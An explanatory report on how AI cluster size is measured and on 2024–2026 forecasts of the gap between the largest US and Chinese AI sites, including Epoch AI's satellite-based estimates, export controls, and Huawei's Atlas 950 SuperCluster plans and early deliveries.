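# Forecasts of a widening gap between the largest US and Chinese AI clusters

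## How the size of an AI cluster is measured

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors that work together to train or run AI models. The largest are in the United States, cost tens of billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. From 2024 on, analysts forecast that American sites drawing a gigawatt (about the output of a nuclear reactor) or more would become far larger than the largest Chinese sites. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, and others forecast that China would match the American sites by using more chips and more electricity.

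US and Chinese clusters are hard to compare because companies and analysts state size in different units, such as chips, megawatts or operations per second. Their figures sometimes cover what runs today and sometimes what an owner hopes to finish in 2028. The choice of unit and date can make the gap look slight or enormous.

### Chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. One chip would need centuries to train a leading model, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. Developers gather the chips in one place mainly because the fastest links between them are short, and slower links leave expensive hardware idle. The computation used to train the most notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.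 In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) attribute most of that growth to larger machines. They also think companies may increasingly spread one training run over several locations as single sites run short of electricity.

Strictly speaking, a cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. A site is a campus of one or more neighbouring data center buildings with a common owner or operator, and it may hold one cluster or several. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centers, counts buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. It does not require the buildings to be networked together. A site's total computing capacity is therefore the most that one training run there could use, and the amount actually available to a run may be much lower.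 For example, three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor) use Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in the world by Epoch AI's count.

### H100-equivalents

The number of chips in an AI cluster is a poor measure of its size because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put an Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 each. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, is about 0.15 H100e. So 100,000 chips could amount to about 15,000 H100e if they are H20s, or about 250,000 if they are B200s or B300s.

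Cluster size is measured against the H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia's data sheet lists this rate as 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and does not apply to most work, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves it to 1.979 × 10¹⁵. For example, SpaceX disclosed in a stock-market filing that the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GB200 processors, each with a peak 8-bit rate of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second without sparsity.

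110,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) = 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

(5.5 × 10²⁰) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 278,000 H100e

The result agrees with the entry for that cluster in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Even a disclosed number can be ambiguous. "GB200" can mean one B200 processor or a module that holds two, and reading the filing the second way would double the result. Epoch AI checks such wording against other evidence, in this case the cooling equipment outside the building.

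H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions against relying on it alone. A chip's real speed also depends on its software and on how fast it can fetch data from memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". A Chinese site and an American site with equal H100e would probably train a model at different speeds.

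American law explains much of the difference between these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm summary, traces how these export controls have widened in uneven steps. They now also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. The licence requirement for chips applies to any company with headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, loosened them by reviewing licence applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in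 force since 19 November, tightened the controls again. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Megawatts, running and planned

Electrical power is easier to observe from outside than chips are, but it is also easier to confuse, because a figure can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the capacity available only to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Unless it has better evidence for a particular site, Epoch AI assumes facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for everyone else. With two buildings running at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene,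 Texas, Epoch AI counted 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power.

Some companies use an even narrower measure. SpaceX's filing gives "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" for those first 110,000 processors, which Epoch AI takes to mean the servers alone. Adding network and other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and adding cooling at the usual rate would give about 335 MW for the facility. Headlines could use any of these three figures, all of which are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

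Mixing planned and operating capacity distorts a comparison of clusters more than mixing IT power with facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists 221 MW of operating IT power at the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, and a projected 700 MW for the third quarter of 2027. Colossus 2, in the US, had 1,246 MW of IT power operating in late November 2026, or 5.6 times as much as the Chinese campus has operating. The ratio falls to 1.8 if Colossus 2's operating IT power is compared with the Chinese campus's planned IT power, and to 1.3 if that plan is given as facility power, about 980 MW. It rises to 9.7 if Colossus 2's planned facility power, roughly 2,140 MW, is compared with the Chinese campus's operating IT power. Measured in H100e, the ratio of operating capacity is 12, because Colossus 2's chips do more arithmetic per megawatt.

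Dates matter for the same reason. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Owners seldom publish all of these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them, largely from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is visible on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and its own searches of satellite images. It distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse by the fans, rows of diesel generators and electrical substation.

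Epoch AI's analysts then count the cooling units and, depending on the type, count or measure their fans. A statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products uses this data to estimate heat rejection capacity, the amount of heat the units can remove. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers and two 5.5-metre fans on each, the model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Lights and power supplies also give off heat, so Epoch AI divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to estimate IT power.

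Getting from megawatts to chips takes an assumption about what is inside. If the owner has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about a quarter before the building opened, and calculates:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the servers. Their combined value is 1.74 for chips from makers other than Nvidia. Multiplying the number of chips by the conversion rate for their type gives H100e.

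The estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, required judgement at every step. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because its buildings have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other four buildings have cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Reportedly, about 76% of server racks across the district were in use, so they scaled that figure down to roughly 216 MW. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, judging by coloured ghosting around the moving fans and, at one building, what looked like water vapour above a tower. Those three account for 170 MW, the operating figure in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which also gives a projected figure of 351 MW for early 2028. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales and allowing four months for delivery and installation, Cottier and Bye arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the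 older 910B, or 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI calculates that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 170 MW probably has between 120 and 240 MW. If the errors at two sites are independent, the ratio between them is accurate to within a factor of about 1.6 at the same confidence. An error of that size could change the order of similar sites but is far too small to erase a twelvefold difference. The evidence for the 1.4 figure is somewhat weak. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's prediction. Where Epoch AI had another reference value for a site, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same values. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's cooling tower model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building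 in Wisconsin, which was implausible for the building's size, because the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers.

Figures in H100e are less certain than figures in megawatts because they also depend on a guess about which chips a site uses. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) lists 169 MW for a site in Hebei province, almost the same power as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e, on the assumption that Alibaba filled it with H20s. If it held Ascend 910Cs instead, its total would be close to Horinger's. SpaceX's disclosures remove most of this uncertainty for Colossus 2, so in a comparison between the two countries the uncertainty is mainly on the Chinese side.

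### What the databases miss

Epoch AI tracked 99 sites in late November 2026, most of them American. It estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. To be included, a site should reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, though Epoch AI accepts smaller ones outside the United States. With some exceptions, it leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The method does not work for some designs, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. American air quality permits fill some of the gaps because they list the number and size of the backup generators, but in many places no such documents are online.

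When comparing the largest sites, low overall coverage matters less than the chance that everyone has overlooked a very large one. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs, examined several of the top contenders in depth, and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A much larger hidden site seems unlikely, but if one exists, the published ratios overstate the American lead.

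The older approach is to collect what owners and journalists have made public. Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, web searches and existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, to assemble data on some 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They estimated power from the reported number of chips, rather than the number of chips from power. When the reported number is accurate, it is better than one inferred from cooling towers. But this approach covers only systems that someone chose to publicise. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which describes the same dataset, puts coverage at 10–20% of computing power in early 2025 and at about 2% for the chips that Nvidia made for China.

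Pilz and colleagues found that 75% of the recorded performance was in the United States and 15% in China, and they consider that split broadly representative. Outsiders can't easily check the Chinese data, because the compilers removed the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures to one significant digit, so that a cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000. They did this after reports that Chinese owners had become less open because American think tanks were writing about their machines.

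## Forecasts that American sites would pull far ahead

Between June 2024 and November 2025, several researchers, a forecasting group and the head of an American AI company published dated predictions about AI computing. They all expected the United States to stay ahead of China. Some extrapolated the size of the world's largest cluster, while others estimated China's future share of the world's AI chips. Hardly anyone predicted how many times larger the biggest American site would be than the biggest Chinese one.

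### A million H100s by 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the earliest of these forecasts in June 2024, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He started from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 and assumed that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years. Outside analysts had estimated that the GPT-4 cluster contained about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which he counted as roughly 10,000 H100e. At that growth rate, the largest cluster would have 100,000 H100e and need 100 MW in 2024. The 2026 cluster would have about a million H100e, need 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. By 2030, the largest cluster would have 100 million H100e, cost over a trillion dollars and need 100 GW, more than a fifth of American electricity production.

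Aschenbrenner based his growth rate for clusters on the computation used to train leading models, which he estimated was rising by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, a year. Clusters don't have to grow as fast as training computation, because runs can also last longer. Pilz and colleagues reported that training computation was growing about fourfold a year and that the largest runs were lengthening by about 1.4 times a year. That leaves roughly 2.9 times a year for cluster growth, close to Aschenbrenner's 3.2. He assumed 1 kW of power per H100e, somewhat less than the 1.4 kW an H100 needed at the time, including its share of cooling and networking. He called all of his figures rough.

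China hardly figures in this forecast. Aschenbrenner worried more that companies would build in the Middle East, where governments were offering plentiful power, and he cited a rumour of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100e. He considered electricity the tightest constraint and thought American natural gas could relieve it if the government loosened its permit rules and companies dropped some of their climate commitments. A 10 GW cluster would use only a few percent of American gas production. His forecast of a million H100e in 2026 is therefore for the world's largest cluster, wherever it was built, and he urged the United States to make sure it was American.

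### Export controls and the next generation of clusters

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to forecasting the gap itself. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched leading American ones at lower cost. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Amodei noted that Colossus, the cluster in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had two to three times as many. In a footnote, he wrote that he expected the gap to "grow greatly on the next generation of clusters, because of export controls".

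He reasoned that smugglers could get tens of thousands of chips past the controls but not millions, because they can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would find $10 billion or $100 billion much harder to hide. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and that several American companies would definitely have that many. China might get them too if the United States enforced the controls badly. He did not expect Chinese-made chips to compete with American ones any time soon. The footnote states no conditions, but the essay as a whole makes the growing gap depend on enforcement.

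Amodei gave no figure for the future gap, and his starting point is questionable. The 50,000 chips were DeepSeek's whole reported stock, across an unknown number of sites, and some were H20s, each worth about 0.15 H100e. Pilz and colleagues thought DeepSeek probably owned about 30,000 H20s, which they left out of their analysis because they couldn't tell whether the chips were in one place. If the other 20,000 chips were as fast as H100s, DeepSeek had about 24,500 H100e in total. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites lists Colossus at 100,000 H100e when Amodei was writing, about four times that total, and at 200,000 from the middle of February, about eight times. Amodei was also arguing for stricter controls, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

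### Extrapolating from real machines

In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues published growth rates for AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of the day. Each system therefore roughly corresponds to a site. Their dataset had 825 entries, of which 470 remained after they excluded planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful cases. They estimated growth from the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, between January 2019 and March 2025.

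The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% interval: 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. Using more chips and using faster chips each contributed a factor of about 1.6 a year. Power requirements doubled every year, and hardware costs nearly did. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 MW. It had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019.

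Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus and applied these rates until 2030. Their figures, which are for June of each year, are well below Aschenbrenner's because growth of 2.5 times a year compounds much more slowly than 3.2 times.

| Year | Largest cluster, forecast of June 2024 | Largest system, forecast of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | 500,000 H100e, 600 MW |
| 2027 | no figure | 1 million H100e, 1 GW |
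| 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW | 3 million H100e, 2 GW |
| 2029 | no figure | 8 million H100e, 5 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW | 20 million H100e, 9 GW |

The April 2025 column is heavily rounded. Growth of 2.5 times a year from 200,000 H100e in March 2025 would give about 630,000 in June 2026 and a million by December 2026. Systems owned by companies had grown faster, at 2.7 times a year, and that rate would give about 690,000 in June 2026. The column's H100e figures are based on 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI's on 8-bit, so the two can differ for chips that lack fast 8-bit arithmetic.

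The researchers checked whether such growth was feasible. They projected that the largest system in 2030 would use two million chips, which would be between 1% and 27% of that year's world production. The hardware would cost $200 billion and the buildings perhaps another $90 billion, which seemed possible given that OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on Stargate. Supplying the electricity looked much harder. They thought 2 GW would probably be feasible in 2028, but 9 GW would be more than any existing industrial facility used. If companies responded by spreading training over several sites, the largest American site would fall behind the trend even if the largest American company kept up with it.

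For China, Pilz and colleagues gave current shares and a general expectation. Their data included American systems totalling 850,000 H100e, Chinese systems totalling 110,000 and European Union systems totalling 50,000. They estimated that the true totals were five to ten times higher. They described the American total as almost nine times the Chinese one, although the rounded figures give 7.7. Their shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are based on 16-bit performance, where the ratio is only about five. The difference probably comes from chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic, which count for less when converted to H100e. Their data covered 10–20% of total Chinese capacity, as estimated by a market research firm, in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as their coverage of the world as a whole.

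China's recorded share had been about 40% at the start of 2022, so by this measure the American lead had widened greatly in three years. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the 40% peak was real or a product of thin data. They expected the United States to keep its lead for at least another six years because it dominated cloud computing and chip design and could deny China the equipment to make advanced chips. They did not project the growth of the largest Chinese system.

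### China's share of the world's chips

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, made a more cautious prediction the same month in a commentary that RAND republished as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He estimated that the United States had 77% of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 12%, yet he expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. He argued that even American companies used only a fraction of their chips to train their leading models, so a country with far fewer chips could still gather enough for one important project. The shortage would instead limit how many companies could compete and how widely they could offer their models.

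Heim thought export controls "may eventually bite harder" if training clusters kept growing. A Chinese cluster might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s. It would then use more electricity, and dividing the work among its chips would be harder. He also pointed to a major failure of the controls. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Heim estimated that they were equivalent to about a million H100s. In principle, that was enough for a cluster as large as the one Aschenbrenner had forecast for 2026, if all the dies were used in one place.

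Also in April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean estimated the chips and electricity this would require. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip production would grow 1.65 times a year, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, and efficiency would improve 1.35 times a year. The leading American company would have access to 15–20% of the 2027 total, or 15 to 20 million H100e, and need about 10 GW of power across all its sites.

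Dean expected China's share of the world's capacity to stay at about 12%. He assumed that the United States would keep enforcing the controls poorly, that smuggling would continue, and that Chinese factories would make large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. But he projected that the share of the world's capacity used for China's most advanced AI work would rise from an estimated 2–3% at the end of 2024 to 12% by the end of 2027, as the country combined its resources in one national effort. In the *AI 2027* scenario itself, this effort is based in a Centralized Development Zone that China sets up in mid-2026.

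The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defended the group's scenario after readers objected that it underestimated China. It put China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 15% and the American share at 75%, and expected both shares, and so the gap, to stay about the same through 2027. By the group's tentative estimate, export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. The group forecast that China would have 10% of the world's capacity in a single project, against 15–20% for the leading American company. It considered this a conservative estimate of the American lead because it assumed weak enforcement of the export controls, rapid concentration in China and hardly any in the United States. The group thought the lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if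 enforcement remained weak.

Taken literally, the idea of a single Chinese zone weakens the claim that American sites would be the largest. Ten percent of Dean's world total for the end of 2027 is 10 million H100e. If the zone held half of that, it would be larger than the 3 million H100e that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for the world's largest system in June 2028. An American company with 15 to 20 million H100e on many campuses could be well ahead overall even if its largest site were smaller than the Chinese zone. The forecasters did not contradict themselves, because they were comparing projects.

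The estimates of China's share agree closely, at 12% to 15%, but they are not independent. Heim co-wrote the study by Pilz and colleagues, and Dean thanked Heim and Pilz for their help. The AI Futures Project supported its own split by citing a dataset of 500 supercomputers, evidently the one from Pilz and colleagues.

### Sites already under construction

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast the growth of individual sites instead of a trend, using construction progress and the companies' own timelines. The database, opened that November, initially covered 13 American sites with a combined capacity of about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered.

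It expected five of them to pass 1 GW of facility power in the first seven months of 2026:

- Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in January
- Colossus 2 in February
- Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March, though this one was borderline
- Meta's Prometheus in May
- OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene in July

Epoch AI also predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site in the world in 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. The leading sites in mid-2024 had about 100,000. A fourteenfold increase by the end of 2026 would mean growth of 2.9 times a year, which is between the rate Pilz and colleagues measured and the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. For later years, Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion would have the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete. It expected Fairwater to be fully running by September 2027, at a total cost of over $100 billion, and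 the first phase of Hyperion to open in January 2028.

A forecast like this depends less on whether a trend continues, since the buildings are already under construction, and the main risk is that they finish late. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from one year to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, so the most important number in the forecast relied on the most ambitious schedule. Epoch AI had no Chinese sites in its database yet and made no prediction about them.

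### The argument behind the forecasts

Most of these forecasters made a version of the same argument. AI companies with more revenue and investment can order more of the newest chips. Newer chips do more arithmetic per megawatt, so a site can do more with the same power, and larger sites help companies develop better models. Better models attract users and investors, who pay for the next site. Pilz and colleagues attributed the rapid growth of AI supercomputers to this cycle. Aschenbrenner based the same argument on revenue. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly doubled in the six months to February 2024, and he argued that investment would keep rising as long as each tenfold increase paid for itself.

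American companies could put far more money into the cycle. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years. Per company and per year, that is about nine times as much. The comparison is rough because the American total includes spending on things other than AI. The AI Futures Project estimated that American companies as a whole outspent Chinese companies on AI chips by only four to one in 2025.

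On this argument, export controls keep Chinese companies from joining the cycle on equal terms. The companies have to buy slower chips, pay more for the same amount of computing and use more electricity to run it. Extra money can only partly make up for this, because the controls also restrict the memory and machinery that a Chinese chipmaker would need to expand. All of Huawei's TSMC dies would have provided less computing power than the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI forecast for Colossus 2 alone.

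The argument is much stronger for a country's total than for its largest site. Export controls may limit how many chips China has, but they don't stop it from putting a large share of them in one place, as Heim and the AI Futures Project recognised. Having the most chips also doesn't guarantee having the largest site, since American companies might find it easier to power ten 1 GW sites than one 10 GW site. Pilz and colleagues saw electricity as the main limit on the largest systems after about 2028. The AI Futures Project thought the United States could find enough electricity until then, but accepted that slower AI progress would favour China, which has a big advantage in energy.

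### Inferring a ratio

Because most forecasters predicted the size of American sites and China's total separately, a forecast of the largest-site ratio (the H100e of the largest American site divided by that of the largest Chinese site) usually has to come from combining them. One way is to assume that the largest site in each country holds the same fraction of the country's total. Taking the end of 2026, Dean's world stock and Chinese share, the AI Futures Project's American share and Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2:

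American total: 75% × 40 million = 30 million H100e

Colossus 2 as a fraction of it: 1.4 million ÷ 30 million ≈ 4.7%

Chinese total: 12% × 40 million = 4.8 million H100e

Largest Chinese site: 4.7% × 4.8 million ≈ 224,000 H100e

Largest-site ratio: 1.4 million ÷ 224,000 ≈ 6.3

The ratio is 75 divided by 12. The world stock and the size of Colossus 2 cancel out, so they affect only the predicted size of the Chinese site. A Chinese share of 15% instead of 12% would lower the ratio to 5. The unit used to measure capacity can make a bigger difference. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects Europe's share of AI computing, cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has 11.5% of the world's capacity in gigawatts. In H100e, EU 2031 puts the share at about 5%, because Chinese hardware is less power-efficient. A 5% share would raise the ratio to 15.

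Dean's estimate of the capacity China uses includes about half of the capacity owned in the rest of the world, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. China's four largest technology companies owned only about 9% of the world total. Excluding chips outside China would make the inferred Chinese site smaller and the ratio larger.

But the result is most sensitive to the assumption that the two countries concentrate their capacity equally, and none of the forecasters offered evidence for it. If China's largest site held 2% of the country's capacity, it would have 96,000 H100e and the ratio would be about 15. To match Colossus 2, China would have to put 29% of its capacity at one site. The AI Futures Project imagined two-thirds of China's capacity in a single project by 2027, although not necessarily at a single site.

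The gap can widen as a difference or as a ratio. If the largest site in each country grew 2.25 times in 2027, in line with Dean's world stock, the difference between them would rise from about 1.2 million H100e to 2.6 million, while the ratio would stay at 6.3. Nearly all of the forecasts imply a growing difference. The ratio would grow only if China's share fell or its chips were spread more thinly across sites than American ones, and only Amodei plainly predicted that the ratio between clusters would grow.

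## Forecasts that China would match them

Huawei responded to the American lead by combining far more chips. In September 2025 it announced that it would sell the world's most powerful AI cluster by the end of 2026. Other forecasts that China would match the US relied on chips China already had, or on its huge and fast-growing electricity supply. Huawei's forecast is the easiest to check because only Huawei promised a particular machine by a particular date.

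### The Atlas 950 SuperCluster

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the Atlas 950 SuperCluster in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The cluster would join 64 of Huawei's basic units, called supernodes or SuperPoDs, and go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026. Each supernode would have 8,192 Ascend chips, with links so fast that the chips act almost as one machine. Xu said the cluster would have 2.5 times as many chips as xAI's Colossus and 1.3 times the computing power, and would "unequivocally be the world's most powerful computing cluster".

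Huawei gave its peak speed for 8-bit numbers as 524 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the conversion is:

(524 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 265,000 H100e

Colossus had 200,000 H100e from February 2025, so Xu's figure of 1.3 times was correct for the machine he named. But he compared a product more than a year from sale with a cluster already running. Two months after the speech, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 processors and slightly more computing power than Huawei planned to get from 524,288 of its own.

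If a customer had installed a whole SuperCluster on one site by the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 had grown as forecast, the ratio between the largest US and Chinese sites would have been about 5.3. The American forecasts of China's total capacity imply a ratio of 6.3. Huawei and the American forecasters disagreed much more about how to describe the numbers than about the numbers themselves.

Xu announced a larger successor for 2027:

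| Machine | Chips | Peak 8-bit speed | H100e | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8 exaFLOPS | 4,000 | Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 | 524 exaFLOPS | 265,000 | Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 30 exaFLOPS | 15,000 | Q4 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | over 1 million | 2,000 exaFLOPS | 1 million | Q4 2027 |

The forecast for 2027 is bolder than the one for 2026. The 2027 machine would have 3.8 times the 2026 machine's computing power, faster annual growth than even Aschenbrenner assumed for the world's largest cluster. It would also be about as large as the system Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for June 2027, putting a Chinese machine only about six months behind their trend.

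Both SuperClusters were products that customers would have to house and power themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) estimated that the first would cover 64,000 square metres, or nine football pitches, not counting cooling and power equipment, and questioned how many companies could accommodate it. Epoch AI projects that a planned Huawei building at Horinger will hold about 76,000 of the same chips and add 135 MW of IT power, or about 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, that SuperCluster would need some 930 MW, almost four times as much as the first cluster at Colossus 2.

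### Many slow chips as one machine

American export controls keep Huawei away from the most advanced chipmaking, and Xu expected manufacturing in mainland China to lag for a relatively long time. Huawei therefore put its effort into connecting chips, where it could draw on three decades of experience making telecoms equipment. In 2026 Xu told a Chinese business outlet that only supernodes and clusters could overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). He accepted that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but was confident that Huawei's products were competitive once it had connected the chips, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026).

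In an ordinary cluster, chips in the same server exchange data quickly, but data sent to another server crosses a slower network. A supernode extends the fast connections across many servers. Zhou Tao, who runs the server business at Lenovo's Chinese infrastructure group, said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that this makes Lenovo's supernodes over 30% more efficient than traditional servers.

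Huawei's first supernode, launched in March 2025, linked 384 Ascend 910C chips. Linking 8,192 is harder because the cabinets stand farther apart. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, and optical cables reach further but fail more often. Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, extended their range to over 200 metres and cut the delay to 2.1 microseconds. He claimed the 8,192-chip supernode would have 56.8 times as many processors as a system Nvidia planned for late 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power.

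In a detailed comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI agreed that Huawei probably competes best in large systems. It thought a big supernode could work well for models made up of many "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text. Such a model can spread its experts over more chips, and most of the messages between the chips are tiny.

But Epoch AI also argued that 8,192 chips in a Huawei supernode are not comparable with 72 in an Nvidia rack. All 72 chips in the rack can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei groups 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full supernode. Data sent between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. The bandwidth Huawei advertises is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive data more slowly. Huawei has not published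 the measurements needed to tell how much this matters.

Faster links also can't raise the SuperCluster's figure of 265,000 H100e, because it counts only peak speed. They can bring the cluster's real speed closer to that peak, but Huawei's weaker software keeps the real speed down. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, and according to Epoch AI it went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run. In an earlier article, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, whenever they could get them, for at least the next few years.

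### What Huawei delivered in 2026

Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 supernode to the public on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Li (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that it had 1,024 chips. That is one eighth of the size Xu had announced and about 500 H100e. Epoch AI describes 1,024 chips as one pod of the design, so the exhibit did not show that Huawei could join eight pods.

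The first commercial service was the same size. Huawei's cloud division scheduled rentals of 1,024-chip Ascend 950 clusters to begin on 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Also in September, Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started up a liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 Ascend 950DT chips, the version intended for the SuperCluster.

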